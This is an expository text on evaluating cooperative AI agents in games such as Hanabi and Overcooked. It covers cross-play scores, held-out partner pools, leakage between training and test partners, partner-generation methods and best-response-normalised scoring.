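The researchers started with three types of neural network and two entropy coefficients, 0.01 and 0.05. Two of the network types, GRU and LSTM, are recurrent, so they carry memory from one step to the next. The third type, feedforward, has no memory and did much worse. They then varied eight details of the training program, including the initial weights, the number of hidden layers, the learning-rate schedule and the discount on later rewards.

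This produced 22 implementations. Wolski and colleagues trained each with eight seeds, giving 176 policies, and a single run took up to nine hours on a graphics processor. They then excluded the eleven implementations with self-play scores below 5, which left 88 policies.

To compare two implementations k and m, they paired every seed of one with every seed of the other:

$$\text{XIXP}(k, m) = \frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} \text{XP}(\pi_{k,i}, \pi_{m,j})$$

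S is the number of seeds, here eight, and XP is the cross-play score of two policies, averaged over both seatings. XIXP (cross-implementation cross-play) is compared with ordinary cross-play between seeds within each implementation.

| Pairing | Mean score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds, same implementation | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

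The difference is 0.04 points. Wolski and colleagues conclude that inter-seed cross-play is a reasonable substitute for the more demanding test, at least for Other-Play.

Suppose two groups each write a self-play program for the three-action game. If both programs choose between actions 1 and 2 at random, pairs average 0 both within and across programs. There is no gap because the seeds already cause as much disagreement as the programs could. But if one program breaks ties in favour of action 1 and the other in favour of action 2, every pair within a program earns 2 and every pair across programs earns −2. Inter-seed cross-play would give both programs a perfect score even though they fail with each other. The missing gap in Yokai is evidence that the details Wolski and colleagues varied do not act as hidden tie-breakers like these.

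The rule for dropping implementations is defensible because a group working alone can measure its own self-play score and would be unlikely to release an agent that plays badly with itself. This defense doesn't apply to the Hanabi averages that Hu and colleagues recalculated without the agent that had the worst cross-play scores. An isolated group couldn't have identified that agent without access to the other groups' agents. The full averages are therefore the ones that describe how agents from isolated groups play together.

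Still, the rule limits the finding to the implementations that worked, only half of the total. It also removed much of the variety. All eleven remaining implementations use recurrent networks, so the result doesn't cover a recurrent agent paired with a feedforward one. The confidence intervals are wide enough to allow a real difference of perhaps a quarter of a point. Wolski and colleagues also changed details of PPO but not of Other-Play, which requires a list of the game's symmetries as input, and independent groups might draw up different lists.

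The study also covers only one game, one underlying learning method and one method for coordinating with strangers. In Hanabi, a single setting can have a very large effect, as the entropy coefficient did in Forkel and Foerster's *Entropy is all you need for Inter-Seed Cross-Play in Hanabi* (2025), an early version of the study described above. Two groups that agreed only to use "independent PPO" could easily choose different values for that coefficient and end up with very different agents. Wolski and colleagues leave open whether their finding holds for other games and methods.

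### Partners from other algorithms

Lucas and Allen (*Any-Play*, 2022) dropped the assumption that an agent and its partner come from the same method. They paired 128 two-player Hanabi agents from nine methods and had each pairing play 2,500 games, almost 41 million in total. Researchers behind earlier papers supplied 104 of the agents, and Lucas and Allen trained the other 24 with their own technique, Any-Play.

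In Any-Play training, one player receives a random number at the start of each game, and the pair earns extra reward if the other player works out the number from the first player's moves. This pushes the first player to develop many recognisable styles and the second to work with all of them. Only the second player takes part in the test.

The table shows five of the nine methods. The last column uses only partners from IQL, VDN and SAD, three methods not designed for cooperation with unfamiliar agents.

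| Method | Self-play | Other runs of the same method | Agents from the other methods | IQL, VDN and SAD agents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD + AUX | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD + AUX + Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| SAD + Any-Play | 21.6 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
| SAD + AUX + Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Off-Belief Learning scored highest when agents from separate runs were paired with each other, and lowest when its agents were paired with those from other methods. It trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if a fixed policy, initially a random one, had made them. This leads separate runs to the same policy, so their agents cooperate almost perfectly. Other methods don't steer agents toward that policy, and an agent that follows it has no special ability to cooperate with theirs. Adding Other-Play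 to SAD + AUX had a similar but milder effect, raising the score between runs by 4.4 points and leaving the score with other methods unchanged.

This doesn't count as a failure in zero-shot coordination, which assumes all designers agree on the method. But a designer can use the score of 24.2 between runs to predict performance only if the other designers also use Off-Belief Learning.

Across the nine methods, Lucas and Allen found a correlation of only 0.24 between a method's score with other runs of the same method (inter-seed cross-play) and its score with other methods. The correlation is this low almost entirely because of Off-Belief Learning, and without it the correlation among the other eight methods in their table is about 0.95. However, seven of those eight build on VDN, and six of those seven also build on SAD. Inter-seed cross-play therefore predicted cooperation across algorithms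 well when the algorithms were closely related, but failed for Off-Belief Learning, the method least like the others.

Lucas and Allen discuss this bias in their pool. Of the 104 agents they received, 92 build on VDN and 74 on SAD. Their best method also had an advantage in the fourth column, where its partners include agents from the other Any-Play variant. It still came first in the last column, which removes that advantage, with 7.4 points out of 25. That score is low, but those partners are difficult for anyone, and SAD agents averaged only 4.5 with one another in this experiment.

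### Partners with a different origin

All 128 agents in that experiment learned Hanabi by trial and error, unlike hand-written agents or agents derived from human play. In their review of test partners, Wang and colleagues call a type of partner unseen if it is distributed differently from the training partners. They count people, imitations of people, hand-written specialists and random agents as unseen, but not agents trained by self-play or agents trained to adapt to strangers, because these tend to resemble the training partners.

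An unfamiliar partner isn't necessarily a useful test. Few partners are less like a trained agent than a random agent is, but nobody wants to deploy an agent alongside a random one. A good score with a hand-written partner is more informative because it shows that the ego agent can work with habits that did not come from reinforcement learning. However, those habits may be very rigid, and several hand-written agents may share them. For example, the Hanabi agents in *JaxAHT* include Cautious, an extension of it called IGGI, and a more daring extension of IGGI called Piers. An ego agent that trained with Cautious has already encountered much of Piers's behavior.

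A partner derived from human play imitates particular people in a particular setting. For Level-Based Foraging, the *JaxAHT* team recorded 1,299 games by 180 participants, who each played with automated partners, and then trained a policy to score well while staying close to the recorded behaviour. An agent's good score with this policy is evidence about people who play as those participants did with those bots. It is weaker evidence about two people playing together, or about people who have had weeks to get used to the agent.

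The kitchen or grid can also be familiar even if the partner is new. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that agents trained in one Overcooked kitchen with FCP or E3T, two methods for teaching cooperation with strangers, scored 0 on all 100 new layouts. So a good score with held-out partners applies only to the task in which the researchers measured it. Ruhdorfer and colleagues object that this work trained its own, more successful agents on variations of known test layouts, which gave them indirect access to the test. Training agents with variations of known test partners would give them the same kind of access.

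### How information crosses the split

Information about the test partners can reach the ego agent indirectly, which can compromise the test even when no policy appears in both the training set and the held-out pool.

Held-out partners can share the training partners' habits if the same program produced both. Suppose a training program settles on action 1 of the three-action game in nine runs out of ten. A researcher trains an ego agent with 20 of the program's policies and tests it with 20 others. The ego agent learns to play action 1 and averages 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 in the test, because most of the test partners also play action 1. With partners from a program that has no such preference, it would average 0 and do worse than an agent that always plays action 3.

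The benchmark in *JaxAHT* has some overlap in how training and test partners are produced. Three of the methods it compares for producing training partners, BRDiv, LBRDiv and CoMeDi, also supplied test partners. A fourth, FCP, uses saved checkpoints of independent PPO runs, and the held-out pool also contains independent PPO agents.

The strongest methods overall were ROTATE, FCP and CoMeDi, and the test set included partners related to FCP and CoMeDi. This can't explain the whole ranking, because ROTATE did well without supplying any test partners, and BRDiv and LBRDiv supplied some but were not among the best. But the results for individual types of partner show an effect of similarity. COLE, often the weakest method, did best with the independent PPO partners, and *JaxAHT* suggests that COLE's training partners closely resemble them.

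Tuning also inflates the held-out score if researchers try many settings for a learning algorithm and choose the one that scores best on the held-out pool. *JaxAHT* tried up to 140 combinations of settings for each method on each task. If 140 combinations were equally good and their measured scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would score about 8 points too high.

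Playing more games with the same partners only partly solves this. If a pool has four partners that always play action 1 and one that always plays action 2, tuning on it will favour settings that lead to action 1, which averages 1.2 with these partners. Another ten thousand games will produce the same average, because the luck comes from which partners were chosen.

With the same pool, reporting the best run as typical would be badly misleading. If researchers train eight self-play agents, about half will play action 1 and score 1.2, and the rest will play action 2 and score −1.2, so the method averages 0.

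The right correction depends on the claim. If the claim is about the method, the researchers should repeat the training with fresh seeds and report every run. If it is about one agent that someone plans to use, they can reasonably choose the best run, but they should then test that agent with new partners. Fresh seeds wouldn't help, because they would produce a different agent.

### Policies written by language models

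Language models make it especially hard to say what is held out. To isolate their runs, Chirra and colleagues started each one in a new session, with no access to the internet or to the other runs' programs and results. They worded the prompt differently for each run so that policies could not depend on identical instructions. Each model also had to choose its final program without seeing any cross-play scores.

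But all runs of one model share the knowledge and habits it acquired in pretraining, when it learned from a huge collection of text. Treutlein and colleagues' stricter version of zero-shot coordination forbids shared parameters, and a single set of parameters generated all of these programs. The pretraining text may also have included the benchmark and published solutions to it.

Chirra and colleagues tested what four of the models knew about Overcooked V2. They asked the models to explain how it differs from the original game, name its six benchmark layouts, give the observations, actions and rewards, describe each layout's coordination problem and a strategy for it, and draw the layouts. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1 using a fixed rubric, and the researchers repeated the procedure three times.

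| Model | Layouts named | Problems and strategies | Drawings | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 6 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6 of 6 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 of 6 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

No model drew any layout exactly right. GPT-6 Astra showed almost no knowledge of the benchmark, yet its programs averaged about 170 points in inter-seed cross-play over the six layouts. Claude Fable 5.1 showed far more knowledge, and its programs averaged about 175. If the models had mainly been reproducing memorized solutions, Astra should have scored much lower than Fable. The best earlier scores on each layout average only about 55.

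Astra's poor answers to questions about this benchmark are limited evidence, because a model may have learned something useful from a text without being able to answer questions about it. The answers also don't rule out that two runs of one model could cooperate simply because they share general habits, such as which counter to use first.

In Hanabi, the models had clearly learned some of the same conventions. Chirra and colleagues tested the four models on the H-group conventions, a written system that many human players use. The models scored 83 to 89 per cent on recalling the conventions and 42 to 75 per cent on applying them to an example. Runs that have learned the same human conventions could use them to coordinate from the start of the game.

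Chirra and colleagues also designed two new Overcooked V2 layouts, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook, whose solutions the models could not have memorised.

| Policies | Block Grid, self-play | Block Grid, cross-play | Pipeline Cook, self-play | Pipeline Cook, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 45 | 64 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67 | 69 | 77 | 73 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74 | 66 | 81 | 77 |
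| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76 | 64 | 80 | 75 |
| Independent PPO | 90 | 31 | 80 | 36 |

The programs cooperated well across runs, and programs from different models also worked together. This is good evidence that the models can produce compatible policies for a kitchen they have never encountered. But cooperating with an unfamiliar partner seems to be easier on the new layouts than on the old ones. Independent PPO agents kept a third or more of their self-play score with unfamiliar partners on the new layouts, while self-play agents on the six original layouts kept about a fifth at best and usually scored below zero.

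New layouts can't remove shared habits, and pairing models from different companies only reduces them, since those models learn from much of the same text. Whether these habits count as a leak depends on which partners the agent is meant to work with. Chirra and colleagues point out that people working with strangers also rely on a common understanding of what actions mean. If the intended partners are people, or programs written by other language models, this understanding will also exist in real use. It may be missing if they are robots whose controllers learned by trial and error, in which case a test using only programs written by language models would overestimate how well the agent works with them.

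### Keeping test partners separate

The *JaxAHT* benchmark uses a validation pool to keep tuning away from the test. It divides partners into three sets with no policy in common:

- Training partners teach the ego agent.
- Validation partners decide which settings to use.
- Test partners produce the reported score.

After choosing the settings, *JaxAHT* retrained each method with a larger budget and evaluated it over five seeds. The results therefore exclude any lucky run that may have won the tuning stage.

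The split separates individual partners, though, not families of partners. The validation partners came from independent PPO, BRDiv, LBRDiv and CoMeDi, and so did many of the test partners, so settings that happen to suit those four families will also look good in the test. Only the hand-written partners and those derived from human play come from families not used in tuning.

*JaxAHT* also publishes its test partners, along with a best response to each. Other researchers can then inspect the pool and check the results, but they can also train on the test partners, deliberately or by accident, and readers of later papers have to trust that they didn't.

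Keeping the partners behind an evaluation interface prevents this. The ego agent plays with them through a server, and its designers never receive the policies. The AH2AC2 challenge does this for Hanabi partners trained on human games. But outsiders can't examine the partners. Scores also leak information, so a team that submits a hundred versions and keeps the best has tuned on the test pool without seeing it. An interface therefore works best with a limit on submissions.

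### Dividing 60 candidates by family

A hypothetical Overcooked study has 60 candidate partners. Eighteen come from six self-play runs, each saved at three skill levels. Another 22 come from methods that train partners to differ from one another (12 from BRDiv and LBRDiv, and 10 from CoMeDi). Eight are hand-written, six imitate recorded human play, and six are programs written by language models. The researchers want to claim that their agent can cooperate with people and with other groups' software.

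A random draw of 20 test partners would be easy, but it would mix relatives. On average, about four of the six self-play runs would have checkpoints both inside and outside the held-out pool. Almost every other test partner would have a close relative in training as well. The researchers can avoid this as follows:

1. **Record where each candidate came from.** Note the algorithm, program, run, checkpoint, human data and language model behind it.
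2. **Group relatives into families.** All checkpoints of a run stay together. LBRDiv is an extension of BRDiv, so their partners form one family. If a language model also writes the ego agent, programs by that model can't serve as distant strangers. The same goes for imitations of people whose recorded games were with one of the training partners.
3. **Assign whole families to each set.** The one exception here is the self-play family, from which two complete runs go into a separate "near" test.

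| Family | Policies | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Four self-play runs | 12 | Training |
| BRDiv and LBRDiv | 12 | Training |
| CoMeDi | 10 | Validation |
| Two other self-play runs | 6 | Near test |
| Hand-written | 8 | Far test |
| Imitations of people | 6 | Far test |
| Programs by language models | 6 | Far test |

4. **Compare behaviour across the sets before training any ego agent.** A hand-written policy and a learned one may play almost identically. The researchers should label such test partners and report them separately, since their scores say little about unfamiliar behaviour.
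5. **Tune with the training and validation partners only.** Any rule for dropping failed runs, such as a minimum self-play score, has to be fixed at this stage too.
6. **Freeze the settings and train again with fresh seeds.** Every run that passes the rule goes into the results.
7. **Run both tests once and report each family separately.** If the results lead the researchers to change the method, the partners they used have become validation partners, and the new version needs a new held-out pool.

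A high near score and a low far score would mean the agent has learned to work with self-play agents in general but not with other kinds of partner. A random split would hide this gap by combining the two scores into a fairly good average.

Dividing by family leaves only a few families in each set. Here the researchers choose all the settings using a single family, CoMeDi, and a different assignment of families might favour a different method. If resources allow, they can repeat the whole study with the families in other roles, tuning and training from scratch each time. If the ranking of methods changes between assignments, it depends on which partners were held out.

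## Choosing which partners go into the test pool

Splitting candidates by family determines which partners may appear in the test. Researchers still have to choose how many of each kind to include, and that choice can change which agent scores highest.

Suppose a share p of the test partners in the three-action game always play action 1 and the rest always play action 2. An ego agent that always plays action 1 then averages

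$$2p - 2(1-p) = 4p - 2$$

while an agent that always plays action 3 earns 1. The first agent wins only if p is above 0.75. In a pool of 20, it scores 1.2 if 16 partners play action 1 and 0.8 if only 14 do. Replacing two partners therefore reverses the ranking.

Partners that always play action 3 instead shrink the difference between the two agents' scores. Both agents earn 1 with them, so filling half the pool with these partners halves the difference. More generally, a pool with many undemanding partners makes all agents look similar.

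The same thing happens with trained agents. Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods in Counter Circuit, an Overcooked kitchen where the cooks walk around a long central counter. COLE came first and HSP fourth when the test partners were self-play agents, but the two switched places when the partners came from ZSC-Eval, the researchers' own procedure. HSP trains its ego agent with partners that have altered rewards, and ZSC-Eval produces its test partners in much the same way. That similarity probably helps HSP, which came first in 13 of the benchmark's 27 comparisons. But HSP also came first with human partners in Counter Circuit, so the similarity can't be the whole explanation.

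### Where candidates come from

Self-play runs are the easiest source of test partners, since a researcher only has to change the seed, but the resulting agents are often alike. Wang and colleagues found that populations trained with MEP, a method that rewards varied behaviour, learned similar behaviour even though they differed in seeds, settings and network designs.

A small change to the reward can help make test partners differ. For Counter Circuit in *ROTATE*, Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) trained three self-play agents with an extra reward for passing onions across the counter, and three others to walk around it counterclockwise. The two groups need different partners. The best scores anyone achieved were also lower with the agents that pass onions (116 to 170 points) than with those that walk (199 to 213).

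Earlier checkpoints of a training run vary the partners' skill but add few new conventions, because each checkpoint is an unfinished version of a policy the researcher already has.

With hand-written partners, a researcher can choose which habits to test. The *JaxAHT* suite has eight for Hanabi, twelve for Level-Based Foraging and three types for Overcooked. One Overcooked type only puts onions in pots, another only plates and delivers soup, and the third does everything. Rules like these take work to write for every new game, and they cover only the habits their author thought of. A narrow specialist also limits the team's score. In Counter Circuit, no agent scored more than 90 points with one of the plating specialists in *ROTATE*. This is one reason to compare each score with the score that the partner's best response gets.

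Training partners on altered rewards is a compromise between self-play and hand-written rules. The researcher chooses what a partner is rewarded or penalised for, and the partner learns its behaviour through training. This takes less work than writing the behaviour by hand, but the partners still vary only in ways the researcher's rewards and penalties allow.

Partners trained to imitate people are limited by the recordings they learn from. For Overcooked, *JaxAHT* uses behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict what a person did in each recorded situation. A small mistake can take a cloned policy into a situation that no recording covers, where it may behave unlike any person. Cloned policies also need new recordings for each new kitchen, and Wang and colleagues argue that they are too uniform to represent the variety of human players.

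### Partners trained to be incompatible

Ordinary self-play may never find some conventions, however many times a researcher runs it. BRDiv searches for them directly by training several partners at once, each with its own response policy. Training raises each partner's return with its own response policy and lowers its return with the policies meant for other partners.

This can miss conventions too, as Rahman, Cui and Stone, in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, showed with a repeated game that has these payoffs:

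| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego agent plays A | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Ego agent plays B | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Ego agent plays C | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The best response to each action is the same action, so a complete set has three partners. Slightly simplified, BRDiv maximises the sum of the matched returns minus a weight α times the sum of the mismatched returns. This comes to 22 − 16α for the complete set and 22 − 12α for a set with one partner that plays A and two that play B. The second set scores higher for every positive α, so training favours a duplicate of B over a partner that plays C. C is penalised because it earns 4 even with partners that play A or B. In the experiments, BRDiv and a similar method called LIPO found only two of the three responses.

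Rahman and colleagues' own method, LBRDiv (also written L-BRDiv), replaces the fixed penalty with conditions. If πᵢ is the i-th partner and ρᵢ is its response, LBRDiv maximises the matched returns subject to

$$J(\rho_j, \pi_i) + \tau \le J(\rho_i, \pi_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\rho_i, \pi_j) + \tau \le J(\rho_i, \pi_i)$$

for all i ≠ j. Each partner has to do better with its own response than with any other, by at least a small margin τ, and each response has to do better with its own partner. Two copies of B break these conditions because each earns 6 with the other's response as well. A, B and C together satisfy them, and LBRDiv found all three. In a version of Level-Based Foraging with six possible orders for collecting three objects, it found five orders in three runs and four in another, which was still more than the other methods found.

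The second condition can exclude a useful response. In the game with the safe action 3, a response that always plays action 3 earns 1 with every partner, so it can't do better with its own partner than with others. But it is the best response to a partner that plays actions 1 and 2 equally often.

These methods also produce few partners at a time. BRDiv plays every partner with every response, so the computation grows with the square of the population size. When Wang, Rahman and colleagues tried larger populations, only two or three partners learned to score at all, and they settled on three or four per run.

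### Partners that spoil the game

A partner may score badly with outsiders because it follows a convention they don't know, or because it ruins the game as soon as it detects an outsider, which researchers call self-sabotage. Methods that train partners to score low in mismatched pairings encourage self-sabotage, since ruining the game is an easy way to lower the score. In Hanabi, a partner can do this by playing cards it knows are unplayable. Such a partner looks ideal in a table of partners against best responses, because it scores well only with its own best response.

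To tell whether a partner is following a convention or has ruined the game, Wang, Rahman and colleagues ask whether anyone could still do well from the situation the partner and the outsider have reached. Someone who knows the convention could take over and score, but nobody could if the game is ruined.

Wang, Rahman and colleagues give the example of a robot cook in a narrow kitchen that stops for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. It works well with a partner that keeps its distance, but once it stops, it blocks the corridor and no partner can finish a dish. The robot might have learned this from a sensible safety rule, so they use the word "sabotage" for training objectives that reward spoiling the game, not for the behaviour itself.

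They tested two objectives for training partners to expose the ego agent's weaknesses. The test game has five rounds and three actions. Two actions allow the players to cooperate, and the third, destructive action costs a point and ends the game. The first objective measures returns only from the start of the game. In more than a third of the 341 possible situations, the partner trained with it almost always chose the destructive action. The second objective also takes into account how well the partner could still do with a good response from situations reached during play. The partner trained with it had a close to zero probability of choosing the destructive action in every situation.

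CoMeDi uses a similar remedy. It trains partners one after another, and each new partner has to score well with a copy of itself and badly with the earlier ones. It also has to score well when play starts from situations produced by partly mismatched conventions, so it can't stop cooperating whenever play becomes unfamiliar.

Rahman and colleagues disagree with excluding saboteurs when generating partners, because real teammates might sabotage too. Their experiment with actions A, B and C doesn't test this view, because they hid all information about the partner from the agents, which made sabotage impossible. Wang, Rahman and colleagues reply in effect that ad hoc teamwork assumes competent partners acting in good faith.

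The agent's intended use should determine which partners go into the test pool. If a robot that stops is already working in the warehouse where the agent will be used, it belongs in the test. If a saboteur exists only because a training method produced it, a low score with it mostly shows that the ego agent didn't guess an arbitrary sequence of moves. In either case, saboteurs need a separate score, because averaging them with other partners would make the result hard to interpret.

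Removing saboteurs by their returns alone can remove honest partners too. For its test pool, *ROTATE* adjusted BRDiv to avoid partners with high matched returns and mismatched returns near zero, but honest partners can have the same pattern. In the ten-lever game, two players who favour different levers each earn 1 with their own partners and 0 with each other.

### How ZSC-Eval selects partners

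ZSC-Eval first produces a large number of candidates and then picks a small, varied set. In Overcooked, the steps are as follows:

1. **Train candidates that have preferences.** Each candidate receives the normal reward r plus a bonus or penalty for certain events:

$$r_w = r + \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k$$

φₖ is 1 when event k happens and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is the candidate's preference weight for that event. The weight for taking an onion from the dispenser, for example, is −20, 0 or 10. A candidate has at most three preferences, and the normal reward stays in the sum to discourage the candidate from spoiling the game.

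2. **Train a best response to each candidate.** The second player in the kitchen learns at the same time but receives only the normal reward. It becomes the approximate best response. The researchers drop any candidate that can't deliver a single soup with its best response. They generated up to 194 candidates for a kitchen.

3. **Describe each best response by what it does.** The description θᵢ is a list of numbers that gives how often each event happens in an average game.

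4. **Compare the descriptions.** The similarity of best responses i and j is the dot product Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ, which means multiplying the two counts for each event and adding up the results.

5. **Pick the subset with the largest determinant.** The determinant is a single number calculated from the subset's similarity matrix. It is large when the descriptions point in different directions and small when some are nearly parallel.

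6. **Add half-skilled versions.** For each selected partner, the researchers add an earlier checkpoint with which the best response earns about half as much. They then train new best responses for the enlarged pool.

Trying every subset is usually impossible. For example, there are about 2 × 10²¹ ways to choose 15 partners from 176. Wang and colleagues therefore draw subsets at random, with probability proportional to each subset's determinant, and keep the best one they find.

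A small example shows how the determinant excludes near-duplicates. Suppose a researcher counts two events and has three candidates, whose best responses do the following in an average game:

| Candidate | Onions its best response puts in pots | Soups its best response delivers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 |

The similarity of A and B is 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13, and the whole matrix is

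$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 13 & 6 \\ 13 & 17 & 7 \\ 6 & 7 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

For a pair, the determinant is the product of the two diagonal entries minus the square of their similarity:

| Pair | Determinant |
|---|---|
| A and B | 10 × 17 − 13² = 1 |
| A and C | 10 × 10 − 6² = 64 |
| B and C | 17 × 10 − 7² = 121 |

The method picks B and C and leaves out A. If you draw the descriptions of A and B as arrows on a sheet of paper, they point in almost the same direction. The determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram that two arrows span, so it is small for A and B.

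B beats A partly because its arrow is longer. A best response that does more of everything therefore has an advantage unrelated to how different it is. Frequent events, such as steps taken, can also outweigh rare ones, such as deliveries. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, reduce the second problem by dividing each count by the highest count for that event among all candidates. They used this procedure to select 12 partners from 60 candidates in Overcooked, and 12 from 24 in another cooking game called Burrito. Because half of the Burrito candidates are selected, the selection can't make the pool much more diverse than the candidates already were.

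The determinant of all three candidates together is zero, even though C is clearly different from the others, because three vectors in a plane enclose no volume. If a researcher counts m events, every set of more than m partners has a determinant of zero, however varied it is, so the method cannot rank pools larger than m. Counting more events helps, and so does adding a small constant to each diagonal entry of the matrix, which keeps the determinant above zero.

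### Different partners, same response

ZSC-Eval compares best responses because partners can behave differently without requiring anything different from the ego agent. Three partners in the three-action game illustrate this:

| Partner | Plays action 1 | Plays action 2 | Plays action 3 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 0% | 0% | Action 1 |
| Second | 80% | 20% | 0% | Action 1 |
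| Third | 50% | 0% | 50% | Action 1 |

Describing the three partners by their own actions gives a determinant of 0.01, which is above zero, so the set counts as varied. But action 1 is the best response to all three, so describing them by their best responses gives a determinant of zero. An ego agent that always plays action 1 would get the best possible score with every partner.

Wang and colleagues compared the two selection methods in Coordination Ring, an Overcooked kitchen. They trained 176 candidate partners and selected subsets of 2 to 15, either by the partners' own behaviour or by that of their best responses. At equal sizes, selecting by best response produced a more diverse set of best responses. That method maximises this diversity, so the more useful finding is that choosing varied partners doesn't automatically produce varied responses. The partners selected by best response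 also used the kitchen counters more often.

The determinants in this comparison rose at first as the subsets grew, then fell, and some were zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger subsets included partners whose descriptions were linear combinations of others. Their list for Overcooked has about thirteen countable events, so a subset of 15 would almost certainly include such partners. The counts also depend on one another, because a cook can deliver a soup only after picking it up, so the number of soups it picks up nearly fixes the total it delivers or puts down. Determinants are comparable only between subsets of the same size.

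Event counts can miss conventions. In Cat & Dog, the light can mean "cat" or "dog". If both animals are equally common, a Bob who follows either convention guesses "cat" in half the games and "dog" in the other half. The two Bobs have identical event counts, yet each loses 10 points with the other's Alice. Similarly, counts of onions and soups can't distinguish cooks who walk clockwise from those who walk counterclockwise, although the two kinds may block each other.

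### Checking the pool by its returns

A table of returns would show both of these differences, because it includes the returns when a partner is paired with the wrong response. *ROTATE* drew candidates for its test pool from independent PPO, BRDiv and hand-written rules, then used such a table to drop those whose matched and mismatched returns were similar.

In the three-action game, this rule would keep "always 1" and "always 2" and drop "always 3". However, it does not exclude saboteurs, because they have the large difference between matched and mismatched returns that the rule selects for.

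Pruning also left an uneven mix of partners:

| Task | Independent PPO | BRDiv | Hand-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 2 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Cramped Room | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Counter Circuit | 6 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Coordination Ring | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Forced Coordination | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |

The last five tasks are Overcooked kitchens. In a plain average over partners, BRDiv partners account for more than half of the score in Forced Coordination and none of it in Counter Circuit. The mix of partners affects how methods compare. Wang, Rahman and colleagues found that FCP, which trains with independent PPO agents, did especially well when tested with such agents, and they make up more than half of the Counter Circuit pool. Averaging within each source first and then across sources would weight the sources equally, but a single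 hand-written partner would then count for a third of the result in Forced Coordination.

Returns can't show why a mismatched response fails, which is why *JaxAHT* also ran the classifier described earlier on recordings of play. Combining the two checks gives four possible results:

| | Recordings look different | Recordings look alike |
|---|---|---|
| **Mismatched returns are much lower** | Different conventions, or sabotage | Brittle best responses |
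| **Mismatched returns are similar** | Differences that don't affect cooperation | Duplicates |

Only partners in the top left cell clearly make the pool more demanding, and a researcher still has to check them for sabotage. The recordings also provide less evidence in some environments than in others. For each pairing of a partner with a best response, *JaxAHT* trained its classifier on 1,024 games of Level-Based Foraging on the small grid, but only 48 of Coordination Ring.

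### Diverse pools and real partners

A pool of test partners can be diverse and still leave out the kind that matters, especially if nobody thought to include the relevant event. Diversity therefore doesn't show that a pool can approximate the partners an agent will meet in use, though Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that theirs can. They acknowledge that the events need careful choice, are hard to list completely and may not fully represent real partners. Their rankings largely agreed with results from human players in the two kitchens where they compared them, but that is evidence about those kitchens, not about diverse pools in general.

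A pool can contain every kind of partner but in the wrong proportions. The determinant does not depend on how common each partner is, and pruning removes easygoing partners who may be very common in practice. Suppose 90 per cent of the partners an agent will meet in the three-action game always play action 1 and the rest always play action 2. An agent that always plays action 1 will average 1.6 in use, compared with 1 for the safe agent. In a diverse pool with one partner of each kind, it averages only 0, so the tester would wrongly choose the safe agent.

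Drawing the pool at random from real partners gives the right proportions on average, but can miss rare kinds of partner. With 20 partners from this population, there is about a one in eight chance that none of them plays action 2. The tester would then not learn that the agent earns −2 with such a partner.

It is usually better to choose a diverse pool and correct the proportions afterwards, because weighting can't supply a score for a kind of partner missing from the pool. If the tester records a separate score for each kind of partner, here 2 and −2, anyone who knows how common each kind is can weight the scores to recover the 1.6. Someone who expects a different mix can reweight the same scores.

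## Turning many pairings into one result

A test with 20 partners gives each agent 20 average returns, which papers usually combine into one number. That number should account for both how common each partner is and how many points good teamwork earns with that partner, which varies widely.

Suppose a pool has one weak partner and one strong partner. A best response earns 20 points with the weak partner and 200 with the strong one. The last column below shows each agent's return as a fraction of the best response's return, averaged over the two partners.

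| | Weak partner | Strong partner | Mean return | Mean share of the best response's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 20 | 200 | 110 | 1 |
| Agent X | 18 | 120 | 69 | 0.75 |
| Agent Y | 8 | 150 | 79 | 0.575 |

Y has the higher mean return, but X has the higher average share of the possible points. X gets 90 per cent with the weak partner and 60 per cent with the strong one, while Y gets 40 and 75 per cent. With the weak partner, only 20 points separate a useless agent from a perfect one, so the raw mean barely reflects how well an agent cooperates with that partner.

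### Dividing by the best response

The last column is the best-response-normalised return. Wang and colleagues introduced it in ZSC-Eval as BR-Prox, short for best response proximity:

$$\text{BR-Prox}(\pi_e) = \mathrm{Aggr}_{k}\; \frac{J(\pi_e, \pi_k)}{J(\widehat{BR}(\pi_k), \pi_k)}$$

The hat marks an approximate best response, and Aggr stands for any way of combining the scores, such as the mean. Wang and colleagues objected that raw returns, such as a mean of 69 points, don't show how much better the agent could have done or account for differences in how high a score each partner makes possible.

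Both rankings of X and Y are valid. The raw mean suits a restaurant that earns money per dish, because every point counts equally. The normalised mean suits the maker of a household assistant who wants every buyer, including the clumsy ones, to get good help. It weights partners equally, so a point with the weak partner counts ten times as much as a point with the strong one.

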